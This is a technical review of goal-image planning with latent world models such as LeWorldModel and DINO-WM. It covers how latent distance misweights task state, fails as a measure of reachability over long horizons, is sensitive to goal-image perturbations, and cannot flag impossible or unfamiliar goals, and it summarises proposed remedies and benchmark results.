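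In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Haidong Hu (2026) tested a simulated agent that pushes a cup, which tips over for good if pushed too hard. Hu trained the same encoder with three common methods of preventing collapse, including LeWorldModel's, and plotted the embeddings of upright and tipped cups along the two directions with the most variance, which also contribute most to distances between embeddings. With all three methods, the tipped cups were mixed in with the upright ones, though a direction with less variance could still separate them. With goals 40 steps away, the planners failed in 38 to 52% of trials, mostly because of irreversible events.

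### Measuring and correcting the weights

Hu and colleagues measured how well latent distance follows the state that matters for each task. They took pairs of frames, computed the squared distance between the embeddings and between the true states (on Push-T, the position of the dot and the position and angle of the block), and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. They then trained a corrected version of LeWorldModel, SCALE, and compared success rates. Reacher, which is new here, is a two-jointed arm that has to match a pose. The success rates are averages over five search budgets, with a variant of CEM as the planner:

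| Task | Correlation: LeWorldModel | SCALE | DINO-WM | Success: LeWorldModel | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

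SCALE adds a penalty to the training loss. Each training step draws 4,096 pairs of frames and computes both distances for each pair, and the penalty is one minus the correlation between the two distances. Training therefore needs the true states, which a simulator supplies, but planning works from images alone and takes no longer than before. Success rates rose on every task. With ordinary CEM, the gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points on Reacher to 11.7 on Two-Room.

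To test whether the weights were responsible, Hu and colleagues trained another version that received the same state information in a different way. A small network had to recover the state from the embedding, which makes the state easy to read but doesn't require it to have much influence. This version's correlations were close to LeWorldModel's. It planned worse than SCALE on four of the five tasks but slightly better on Push-T, where it reached 69.1% success with a correlation of only 0.18.

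The table also shows that the correlation is a poor guide for comparing different models. On Push-T, DINO-WM has a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel but succeeds less often. One possible explanation is that DINO-WM's relative forecast error on that task is about eight times as large. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate, with one term for misaligned distances and another for forecast errors. The bound is too loose to predict results. With 300 candidates, a correlation of 0.9 and perfect forecasts, it still allows a loss of about 11 standard deviations.

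### The robot's hand against the object

The invented example with the arm and the mug resembles results from a common robot benchmark. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the Meta-World model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder that Terver and colleagues released with their study of JEPA-WMs. They placed the simulated arm and the object independently, in 30 arrangements per task. In one set of images only the hand was out of place, by 5 cm, and in the other only the object was, by just enough for the trial to count as a failure. Across nine tasks with objects, the planning objective penalized the misplaced hand between 2.6 and 14 times as much as the misplaced object.

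The encoder's features still contained the object's position, which a linear probe found to within 0.14 to 0.77 of the distance that separates success from failure. But patches showing the robot filled about half the image and carried 72 to 79% of the squared distance. Besides DINOv2, the bias appeared with V-JEPA 2 and two encoders trained on captioned images, although one of these weighted hand and object equally on one task. It was stronger for raw pixels, at 6.3 to 35 times. Embeddings therefore reduce but don't remove the problem that Ebert and colleagues found with comparing pixels.

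The exact ratio depends on the choice of 5 cm, and a smaller shift of the hand would produce a lower cost. The planning trials are stronger evidence. Sakib and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, so every forecast was exact, and gave the planner the final goal image. With the released cost function, the planner solved 0 of 72 episodes across six object tasks, such as pushing a button or opening a window. But it closed a drawer every time, and it succeeded in 96% of trials on a task where only the arm's position matters.

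The forecasts were exact, so the predictor was not the cause, but the search still looked only a short way ahead. To open a window, the arm may first have to move away from its final pose, which raises the cost before the window moves. The planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes when the same cost compared the outcome with a nearby frame from a demonstration. The proposed remedy, Graph Anchors, builds on this idea. The heavy weight on the arm therefore does the most harm when the arm can match the goal image without touching the object.

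### Which object dominates on Push-T

Hu and colleagues took LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.13 on Push-T as a sign that the task state barely influences latent distance. Sakib and colleagues found that latent distance orders the block's true progress correctly only 54% of the time, which they attribute to the moving dot dominating the changes in the image.

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reach the opposite conclusion with a more direct test. They re-rendered 4,000 Push-T scenes, changing one thing at a time. Moving the block by one pixel shifted LeWorldModel's embedding by an average of 0.82, compared with 0.28 for the dot. They then copied only the block's position and angle from one scene into another, which reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes' embeddings. Copying only the dot's position reproduced 44%.

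They also found the 0.13 correlation, but they attribute it to saturation. Latent distance rises steeply as the block moves and soon levels off, so most random pairs of scenes are about equally far apart in latent space. The correlation was 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.11 among the rest. Saturation thus explains much of the low figure, though 0.41 is still only a moderate correlation.

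Bhosikar and colleagues' result is the better evidence for Push-T because they varied the block and the dot separately. The other results mostly fit it. Sakib and colleagues found that latent distance ordered the block's progress correctly 80% of the time near the goal and about half the time further away, which is what saturation would produce. Saturation would also explain why Hu and colleagues could improve planning on Push-T without raising the correlation. The dot may still account for much of the change from one frame to the next, since it moves almost constantly while the block moves only when pushed.

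This is consistent with the Meta-World result, which comes from a different encoder and a robot that fills half the picture. The weights depend on the encoder and the scene, so a measurement on one system is weak evidence about another.

### Changes that people cannot see

Changes that a person would not notice can still move an embedding. Bhosikar and colleagues made an invisible change to the Push-T goal image, and success fell from 87% to 32% over 300 episodes. Random noise of twice the strength had no effect, so the encoder isn't sensitive to small changes in general. The planner worked normally but pursued the wrong goal. With a stronger version of the change, the block ended closer to a false target than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

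The same kind of change cut success from 86% to 38% on Two-Room, from 61% to 30% on Reacher and from 70% to 54% on OGBench-Cube. The drop on Cube was smaller partly because the cube was already close enough to its target at the start of 73% of episodes. LeWorldModel can flag camera frames that differ from its predictions, but this check doesn't cover the goal image, which the model never predicts. Bhosikar and colleagues had the encoder's published weights and edited the digital image directly, so their result doesn't show that someone without such access could mislead a robot by changing the physical scene.

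When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew Reacher scenes with their own software, the chequered floor came out slightly shifted from its position in the training images. The arm was in exactly the same pose, but the squared latent distance between the old and new images was 223, compared with 193 for a real arm movement of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). Using the redrawn image as the goal roughly halved success, from 56% to between 27% and 30%, even though no attack was involved.

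### Useful invariances and who chooses them

An encoder that ignored the floor pattern would have done better on Reacher. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) count texture, lighting and sensor noise among the variations that are irrelevant or even harmful to control in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*. If the operator photographs the shelf in the morning and the robot works in the evening, the light will differ whatever the arm does. If lighting had its own coordinate in the embedding, this difference would add the same amount to every plan's squared distance from the goal, so the ranking of plans wouldn't change. The Reacher floor suggests that real embeddings don't separate irrelevant variations this cleanly.

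An invariance that helps with one task can ruin another. A robot that has to switch on a lamp needs an encoder that registers light, and a robot that has to fetch the blue mug rather than the green one needs an encoder that registers colour. But training fixes the encoder's invariances before the operator picks a goal.

Nobody deliberately chooses the invariances in LeWorldModel. As Liu and colleagues point out, its regularizer constrains the overall distribution of the embeddings but doesn't specify which aspects of the physical state they should retain. In DINO-WM, the invariances come from DINOv2, which its developers trained as a general image encoder. In SCALE, Hu and colleagues selected the state variables themselves, following what they call a "simple human prior", and left out velocities and redundant coordinates. When they used the simulator's full state, success changed by at most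 1.2 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons. Their selection therefore mattered little, although the full state is also limited to the variables that the simulator's designers included.

Liu and colleagues also use measured states. Their model has to recover the action between two frames from the embeddings, and they added a requirement to recover the physical state too. This raised success from 63% to 85% on Reacher and from 83% to 98% on Push-T. Zhu and colleagues require the positions or outlines of the objects that matter for the task. An object detector can supply these, but someone has to decide which objects matter.

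Training can also work without such labels. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) trains LeWorldModel to forecast several steps ahead and adds two losses. One trains the encoder to produce embeddings that reveal the action between two frames, and the other makes it possible to infer the earlier frame's embedding from the later one. Success rose from 57.7% to 80.7% on Scene and from 66.5% to 82.6% on Cube. With this training, the robot's own actions largely determine what the embedding must record. That suits a mug that the robot is about to lift, but recovering the action gives the encoder no reason to register a glass next to it that the robot never touched in the recordings.

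## Latent distance as a measure of progress

A planner that minimizes latent distance uses it as a measure of how much work is left. This can fail for goals that are reachable but far away, even if the encoder captures everything relevant and weights each part sensibly, because two scenes can look alike and still be many actions apart.

### Near in the picture, far by the door

In Two-Room, the dot can start just left of the wall with the goal just right of it, 10 units away, and the door 60 units further up. The current image nearly matches the goal image, but the dot has to travel about 120 units to reach the goal. If the dot were in the right-hand room, 40 units from the goal, it would have only a third of that distance left, but the image would match less well. A planner that prefers the better match therefore keeps the dot against the wall.

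What the planner needs is a measure of reachability, such as $D^*(s,g)$, the smallest number of steps that leads from state $s$ to goal $g$. Going by way of some other state $w$ is one of the possible routes, so

$$D^*(s,g) \le D^*(s,w) + D^*(w,g)$$

The latent distance between two states is always the same in both directions, but Bai and Xiong point out in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (2026) that the number of steps need not be. For example, knocking a mug off a shelf takes one step, and putting it back takes dozens.

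The difference between latent distance and reachability matters because planners look only a few steps ahead. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a planner can stand still forever, even if every forecast is exact and every search finds the best plan.

In their example, all states lie on the curve $(s, s^2)$ and the goal is the point $(2, 4)$. An action raises $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The squared distance to the goal is

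$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

At $s = -1$ the distance is 18. Five full actions bring $s$ to −0.375, where the distance is 20.5, and every smaller movement also ends above 18. The best plan is therefore to do nothing, and the planner gets the same result each time it replans. It would need to plan 11 actions ahead to find a plan that lowers the distance.

### The Two-Room study

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) looked for this problem in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps ahead in a recording, but only 26% of goals 100 steps ahead, with 50 trials at each distance.

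The predictor, the obvious possible cause of the problem, still forecast well at three times the planner's 25-step horizon. Singh ran it forward under recorded actions and compared its error with that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% of the baseline's after 25 steps and 19% after 75.

Singh then compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions:

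| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance stops rising when the dot is about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond 120. It falls only about 4% from its peak, so the long plateau probably hurts planning more than the reversal does. A dot 80 units from the goal and a dot 250 units away have almost the same cost, which gives the planner little basis for choosing the nearer one. In 26 of the 37 failed trials with distant goals, the dot ended up farther from the goal than it started.

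The embedding does contain the dot's position. A linear probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. Singh therefore left the encoder and predictor unchanged and replaced only the cost, in two ways. The first replacement decodes the predicted and goal positions with the probe and measures the distance between them. The second, which needs no position data, is a small network that Singh trained on pairs of frames from the same recording to predict how many steps apart they were.

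| Cost | Across the wall, relative to same room | Success, goals 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

The middle column compares pairs of positions at the same straight-line distance. When the wall lies between them, the learned number of steps is 24% higher, while latent distance is slightly lower. Singh concludes that a planner needs a measure of reachability rather than proximity, because planning works better with the learned cost than with decoded positions, even though the learned cost correlates less with straight-line distance (0.82 against 0.99). The improvement over the 26% success rate with latent distance is far too large to be chance. The difference between the two new costs, 49 successes with the learned cost and 44 with decoded positions, is too small to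 show that accounting for the wall helped.

With the LeWorldModel weights that Maes and colleagues released, planning with the learned number of steps reached 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for decoded positions and 14% for latent distance. Singh attributes the learned cost's weaker result than decoded positions to how the small network that estimates the number of steps was trained. It learned from embeddings of real frames, but the planner applies it to predicted embeddings, which drift further from the real ones in LeWorldModel than in Singh's own model. The network's error was 74% higher on predicted embeddings than on real ones with LeWorldModel, and 3% higher with Singh's model.

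That explanation is probably incomplete. The 34% comes from an improved version that Singh had also trained on predicted embeddings. This training cut the extra error to 11%, but the improved version still lost by a wide margin. The error test used recorded actions, whereas the planner searches thousands of unusual action sequences for a low cost, so it may find the embeddings on which the network is wrong.

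The study covers one environment and four trained models, each from a single training run. But *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently reports much the same result. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the number of steps between recorded frames. Using its predictions as the planning cost raised LeWorldModel's success on distant Two-Room goals from 7.0% to 96.7% over three training runs, and PLDM's from 32.7% to 84.0%. Success fell to zero when they shuffled the step counts during training, so not every learned cost works. On another navigation task, the network raised success from 15.0% to 87.5%.

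Li and colleagues also investigated why latent distance had failed. The embedding directions that encode the dot's position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance. Planning with only those directions succeeded in 90.8% of trials, compared with 1.7% when planning with all the others.

### Why the distance levels off

Singh does not explain the plateau, but part of it may come from LeWorldModel's regularizer, which favours a standard normal distribution, here in 192 dimensions. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, calculate how far apart two unrelated points in such a distribution are. Each coordinate contributes 2 to the squared distance on average, so the typical distance is $\sqrt{384}$, or 19.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. Singh's plateau lies just above this value. For two frames $h$ steps apart in a recording, with embeddings of length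 $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - z_{t+h} \rVert^2 = 2d\,(1 - \rho_h)$$

where $\rho_h$ is the average correlation between their coordinates. Once the two embeddings are uncorrelated, moving the frames further apart no longer raises the average distance.

The regularizer can't be the only cause, because Sakib and colleagues found a similar loss of direction with six kinds of representation, including frozen DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 encoders and raw pixels. They tested whether latent distance could identify which of two states neighbouring the current one in a maze was truly closer to the goal. Right next to the goal, it did so almost every time. Six moves away, it did so in 50 to 59% of cases, where 50% is chance. With raw pixels, this happens because once the dot no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, the two images differ by one missing dot and one extra dot, however far apart the dots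 are.

Training can also affect how well latent distance tracks true distance. Singh compared four versions of the model and found that the planner reached a larger share of distant goals when the rank correlation between the two distances was higher, from 14% at a correlation of 0.42 to 80% at 0.87. The most successful version had the largest error in predicting the next embedding, so choosing a model by its prediction loss would have ruled it out. Singh describes success as falling steadily as prediction accuracy improves, but the published figures don't quite fit that. Errors of 0.12, 0.41 and 0.83 went with success rates of 26%, 14% and 80%. The versions also differed in several training settings at once, so we can't tell from the comparison what produced the better distances.

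### Forecast errors and the placing of the target

In these navigation tasks, a better cost was enough. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, asked what limits a planner on 16 Meta-World tasks, where an arm handles objects. Their planner looked five control steps ahead. The target was a state from a successful demonstration, either five or twenty control steps further on. They tested a world model built on the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and then put the real simulator in its place, so that every forecast was exact:

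| Target | World model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead | 76% | 92% |
| 20 steps ahead | 40% | 41% |

With the distant target, perfect forecasts made almost no difference. The simulator version also replaced latent distance with the true distance of the hand, the gripper opening and the object from their target values. The fall from 92% to 41% therefore came from neither the predictor nor the encoder, but from a target that lies beyond the forecast combined with a cost that works only if every useful step brings the arm closer.

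With the nearby target, the simulator did 16 percentage points better. Both forecast errors and the weaknesses of latent distance contribute to this gap, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better forecasts but did not extend the distance over which the planner could rank actions reliably, whereas forecasting further ahead did. When the target was a picture of the finished task, looking thirty steps ahead instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% with the same computation, and to 52% with six times as much. The nearby targets from demonstrations still did better, at 76%.

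The planner therefore needs either a cost function that measures the whole remaining route or a target within its prediction horizon, and researchers have tried both.

### Learning a cost that follows the route

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder itself so that latent distance approximates travel time. They define $V(s,g) = -\lVert \mathrm{enc}(s) - \mathrm{enc}(g) \rVert$ and push it towards

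$$V(s_t, g) \approx -1 + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}, g)$$

for successive recorded states. With $\gamma$ just below 1, the distance from one state should be about one step more than the distance from the next. The loss penalizes distances that are too long more heavily than those that are too short, so the result leans towards the faster of the recorded routes.

On a wall-and-door task with small movements, this raised success from 55% to 63%, and a directed version, whose distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, reached 71%. In a maze, the symmetric version reached 49%, slightly below an ordinary JEPA's 54%, while the directed version reached 63%. Destrade and colleagues expect the learned distances to be least accurate far from the goal, where latent distance most needs correcting, because training examples are sparse there and discounting by $\gamma$ flattens the values.

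Bai and Xiong keep LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor but train them together with a directed cost, which is trained to match the number of recorded steps between two frames. Planning with this cost raised success on Two-Room from 97.4% to 100%, though the baseline left little room to improve. For Push-T and OGBench-Cube, they planned with plain latent distance instead. The additional training still helped there, by 14.2 percentage points on Cube, because it had changed the embeddings. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses recorded step counts to estimate whether one state can lead to another within a given number of steps.

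Results are generally weaker on tasks with contact. On Push-T, Li and colleagues tried a cost trained on the task's true state, which is more informative than recorded step counts. It raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps ahead and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps ahead. The chosen plans came much closer to the goal than these rates suggest, but pushing a block also requires accurate forecasts of contact and a way to recover from a bad push.

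A third method collects new experience but leaves the encoder and world model unchanged. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) adds a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the predicted and goal embeddings before the planner compares them. The planner first starts near the goal, where plain latent distance works. Later frames in a successful run should be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so the adapter learns to give them a lower cost. With the improved cost, the planner can succeed from slightly farther away, and these runs provide the next training examples.

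In DotWall, another task with two rooms and a door, success rose from 54% to 98%. Most of the gain came from goals in the opposite room, where successes went from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%. The adapter also ranked positions better after Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the door, although they did not test planning in those layouts.

This method requires practice attempts. In DotWall, it took 6,121, each labeled as a success or failure, from starting points spread around 12 training goals. Those starting points only had to cover the two coordinates of a ball on a flat surface. A kitchen has many more coordinates, and somebody would have to keep putting the mug back at chosen distances from the shelf.

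### Aiming at nearer targets

Other planners still use latent distance, but only close to the target, where it works. Anchored Planning (Liu, Fang and colleagues) searches the training recordings for a stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal image. It then aims for the frame five steps after the start of that stretch, executes up to five actions and searches again. Over four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, this raised a five-step planner's average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8%, with no training. LeWorldModel's own planner, which plans 25 steps at a time, reached 26.6%.

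Anchored Planning requires the number of steps to the goal and a single recording that covers the whole route. Sakib and colleagues tested it on Push-T with goals 150 steps away. Success fell from 65% to 16% when they gave it half the true step count, and to zero when they gave it three times the true count.

Their own method, Graph Anchors, can join parts of different recordings. It stores every fifth frame of the training data as a point in a graph. It links successive stored frames of a recording, and also links frames from different recordings if their embeddings are about as close as those of two successive stored frames. Latent distance is reliable at that range. Of nearly a million such links checked in a maze, none went through a wall. The planner finds the shortest path through the graph from the current frame to the goal, aims at a frame a few links ahead, and repeats this after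 every plan. For goals 200 steps away in this maze, success rose from 13% to 85%. Doubling the forecast length and more than tripling the number of candidates, while still aiming at the final goal, gave only 28%.

On Push-T, the shortest path often jumped between two recordings in which the block was in slightly different places. No recorded push connects the two positions, so the planner could not always make the jump. Sakib and colleagues therefore made each jump count as much as three ordinary links when computing the shortest path. With goals 150 steps away, the success rate was 5% for LeWorldModel, 30% for Graph Anchors without this penalty, and 71% for Graph Anchors with it.

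The settings do not carry over between kinds of task. The settings that scored 71% on Push-T scored only 13% in a large maze, where the navigation settings scored 76%. On OGBench-Cube, the method scored 39%, below Anchored Planning's 53%, partly because a recorded route doesn't help if the gripper misses the cube.

The remedies differ mostly in what they need:

| Remedy | What it needs | Success, before and after |
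|---|---|---|
| Value-shaped embeddings (Destrade and colleagues) | A new encoder, trained on recordings | Wall task, small movements: 55% to 71% |
| Learned step count (Li and colleagues) | A small network and recordings that cross the door often enough | Two-Room, distant goals: 7.0% to 96.7% |
| Adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | New attempts, a success signal and a choice of starting points | DotWall: 54% to 98% |
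| Anchored Planning (Liu, Fang and colleagues) | A recording of the whole route and the number of steps to the goal | Four tasks: 9.2% to 59.8% |
| Graph Anchors (Sakib and colleagues) | Recordings that together cover the route | Push-T, 150 steps: 5% to 71% |

The rates come from different tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhao and colleagues instead train a second, coarser embedding and predictor for long distances. Their method reached 92.5% of Two-Room goals 100 steps away, compared with 27.0% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, it reached only 41.3%, compared with 20.0% for LeWorldModel.

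### The recordings become part of the objective

With plain latent distance, the cost of an outcome depends only on the encoder and the goal image. A learned step count also depends on the behaviour of whoever or whatever produced the recordings. If a recording goes from state $s$ to state $g$ in $n$ steps, this shows only that $D^*(s,g) \le n$, because the agent may have taken a longer route than necessary. In Singh's trials the goals lay 100 recorded steps ahead, but the planner with the learned cost typically reached them in 24 to 49 steps.

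If all recorded routes were too long by the same factor, the planner would still rank outcomes correctly, but uneven delays can change the ranking. Suppose a mug halfway up the direct route from counter to shelf is 5 steps from the shelf, but the people in the recordings usually stopped there to make room, so the typical count is 25. A mug held over the sink is 12 steps away, and people usually took 15. A planner that minimizes the learned count would move the mug over the sink. If it had learned from recordings of other people, it could have moved the mug straight up for the same goal photograph.

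Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, write that a key consideration is which policy, or way of choosing actions, a temporal distance reflects. Methods that learn directly from how far apart in time states appear in recordings often estimate the travel time of the policy that collected the data, which may be much longer than the shortest possible time.

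A test by Li and colleagues shows how much the recorded pairs used to train the cost can matter. The planner reached none of its goals when door crossings were rare among those pairs, and all of its goals when the pairs included balanced examples of crossings. The world model and the planner's settings were the same both times, though the test used only one trained model. An operator who supplies only a photograph cannot tell which of the two costs the robot is using.

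Training can reduce how much the learned distance depends on the recorded behaviour. If one recording takes the mug from the counter to the stove in 5 steps and another takes it from the stove to the shelf in 7, the triangle inequality implies that the shelf is at most 12 steps from the counter, even if no recording shows the whole trip. Myers and colleagues build this inequality into the network and add two conditions that tie the distances to the effects of single actions. They prove that the ideal version of their method learns the optimal distance whatever policy collected the data. The proof assumes that the recordings cover every state and every action, which recordings of a real kitchen won't come close to doing.

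Planners that aim at nearby recorded frames depend on past behaviour even more directly, because each intermediate target shows something an agent once did. This dependence helped on Push-T, where the added penalty raised Graph Anchors from 30% to 71% by keeping the planner on routes that an earlier agent had followed.

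## Goals that are unreachable, impossible or unfamiliar

The remedies in the previous section all assume that some sequence of actions leads to the goal. An operator's photograph may show a state that no actions can reach, and these planners have no way to report that.

### The planner always returns a plan

By the end of a search, the planner has evaluated a finite set $S$ of action sequences. Each sequence $a$ has a cost $J(a)$, the latent distance between its predicted outcome and the goal embedding. The search yields two things:

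$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in S} J(a), \qquad r = \min_{a \in S} J(a)$$

The planner scores a finite number of plans, so a lowest-cost plan $a^*$ exists for every goal image, even a photograph of a kitchen the robot is not in. In *Fast-JEPA*, as in the other planners, the robot executes that plan. Only the remaining distance $r$ indicates how badly the plan fits the goal, and $r$ does not affect what the robot does. If an impossible detail in the image adds 500 to the cost of every plan, the ranking stays the same and the robot behaves as if the detail were not there.

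A robot may stay still because that is the best plan available, or because it has reached the goal. The example by Liu and colleagues shows that it can also stay still forever when the goal is merely far away. An operator can therefore infer very little from seeing that a robot isn't moving.

### Four kinds of bad goal

A goal image can go wrong in at least four ways:

- No route exists. The picture shows a possible arrangement, but the robot can't get there from the present one. The mug belongs in a cabinet that the gripper can't open, or it was whole in the photograph and has since broken.
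- The picture is physically impossible. Someone has edited the mug into the image half a metre above the counter, with nothing under it.
- The picture does not match the present scene. It shows a plate that is now in the dishwasher, or it comes from another camera or another time of day. The task may be easy, but no outcome will look like the picture.
- The goal is unlike the training data. The robot could put the mug upside down on the shelf, but no recording shows anything similar, so the encoder or the predictor may get it wrong.

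Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, formally distinguish targets that don't exist in the environment from targets that exist but can't be reached from the current state. In their test game, an agent needs a sword and a shield, and it can't drop either one. Once it picks up the sword, it can no longer reach any state without the sword, though it could one step earlier.

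*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark of when robots should decline a language instruction. It covers missing objects, physical impossibility, missing capabilities and false premises, where the requested state already holds. Planning with a goal image handles false premises well because the current view already matches the image, so doing nothing minimizes the planner's objective.

### A compromise nobody asked for

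Take the edited photograph with the mug hovering 50 cm above the counter and the arm folded away. Suppose that the embedding records three things in centimetres: the mug's sideways position, its height and the hand's position. Nothing in this kitchen can support a mug at that spot. A hot toaster oven, 30 cm high, stands 20 cm to one side. The planner compares these end states:

| End state | Sideways error | Height error | Hand error | Squared distance |
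|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the counter, directly below the pictured spot | 0 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Arm holding the mug at the pictured spot | 0 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Mug on the toaster oven | 20 | 20 | 0 | 800 |

The robot puts the mug on the hot oven, where neither the mug's position nor its height matches the picture. The operator would probably have preferred the robot to leave the mug alone and report a problem.

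When a goal is impossible, the weights in the embedding affect what the planner does even if its forecasts and search are perfect. If the encoder scales the hand's coordinate by 0.4, holding the mug in the air gives an objective value of $(0.4 \times 60)^2 = 576$. That is now the lowest value available, so the arm holds the mug there for as long as the controller runs.

### Goals that the recordings left out

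A goal can look ordinary and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from FourRooms, a 13 × 13 grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Recording stopped whenever the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started there. The agent's position, decoded from the embedding, was accurate to within about 0.005 cells everywhere else but was 10.5 cells off at the goal. No forecast could end at the goal, and the planning success rate was 0.00.

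One-step predictions, longer forecasts and position decoding all looked perfect in the usual checks, because those checks used recorded states, which did not include the goal state. When Li and colleagues let the agent that collected the recordings walk through the goal, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every run.

The goal did appear at the end of transitions, as a prediction target. But a separate copy of the encoder computes the targets, as in the training of V-JEPA 2, which is probably why the main encoder never learned to represent the goal. LeWorldModel trains a single encoder on both frames, so it may be less prone to this problem. Still, ending a recording the moment the mug touches the shelf risks leaving out the state that the operator will ask for.

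*AnyGoal* tests a milder kind of unfamiliarity. In its eight variants of four standard tasks, every position and action lies within the range of the training data, but their combinations are rare. In Avoid-T, for example, the dot from Push-T has to avoid the block. A model trained on Push-T does poorly at this, though it takes only simple navigation.

One likely reason is that the predictor can achieve a low training loss by learning what usually happens next, without relying much on the action it receives. In the Push-T recordings, for example, a dot far from the block nearly always moves towards it. To test for this, the researchers kept the state fixed, swapped in other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in the regions where the recorded behaviour was most uniform, so a planner has little basis for choosing between actions there.

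They also gave some predictors the true state instead of an image, to separate the encoder's errors from the predictor's. Planning then stayed as good or improved in the variants without contact, but still got worse in those that require pushing or gripping, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In the Two-Room variant, models that work from images became more accurate at prediction but worse at planning. Prediction accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a goal is unfamiliar.

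### Changed conditions

*Fast-JEPA* introduced a benchmark called DynaGoal, which takes models trained on four ordinary tasks and changes the conditions without retraining them. In its Shift tests, the target in Push-T drifts, the targets in Reacher and Cube switch partway through, and the door in Two-Room keeps moving. The Deadline tests instead limit the total time for planning and moving. In both, a slow planner loses time while it computes. GC-IDM and INTACT, two of the other methods in the comparison, learn to propose actions directly. These are averages over the four tasks, with planning times from the Shift tests:

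| Method | Original tasks | Shift | Deadline | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 82.4% | 1.8% | 12.3% | 768 ms |
| GC-IDM | 96.3% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 170 ms |
| INTACT | 95.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% | 25 ms |
| Fast-JEPA | 96.5% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 13 ms |

Much of LeWorldModel's sharp drop in performance on the Shift tests probably comes from slow planning rather than an inability to cope with change, since it also fails most of the Deadline tests. The Shift tests also have stricter success criteria. In Reacher and Cube, for example, the agent has to reach the target both before and after the switch. Speed doesn't explain everything, though, because Fast-JEPA still did best on three of the four tasks when the benchmark imposed the same delay on every method. None of these tests uses an impossible goal.

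A goal photograph goes out of date when the target moves. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) avoids this problem in its moving-goal tests because its software draws a new goal picture at every step. With a kitchen robot, someone would have to keep taking new photographs of a result that doesn't exist yet.

As the camera moved, the error in the directions that V-JEPA 2-AC infers grew almost linearly over the roughly 50 degrees its developers tested. They had trained the model only on views from the left. Adding views from the right, without giving the model the camera's position, had made it worse.

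Replanning can compensate for a moderate error of this kind. If the robot moves the right distance but its direction is off by an angle $\theta$, the remaining distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times what it was. At 30 degrees this factor is about half, so three movements leave 14% of the original distance. At 60 degrees the factor is 1, so the robot gets no closer.

Replanning helps here because the goal image and the live images come from the same camera, so the target is right even though the movements are wrong. If the goal image comes from a different camera, the target is wrong and every new plan leads toward it. Bhosikar and colleagues found that even imperceptible changes to a goal image can redirect the planner in this way.

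### Impossible and machine-made pictures

Few tests appear to give world-model planners an impossible goal image. Most benchmarks take their goals from recordings or a simulator, which rules out impossible ones. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in goal images, which may contain information that nobody would have when using the robot in practice.

Image generators can produce a picture of something that hasn't happened yet. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several systems that use them. SuSIE edits the current camera image into a subgoal image, and DALL-E-Bot generates a picture of the desired arrangement of a scene. But a generator can learn what kitchens look like without learning what this robot can reach, or even that the toaster oven is in the way, so its pictures could be bad goals of all four kinds.

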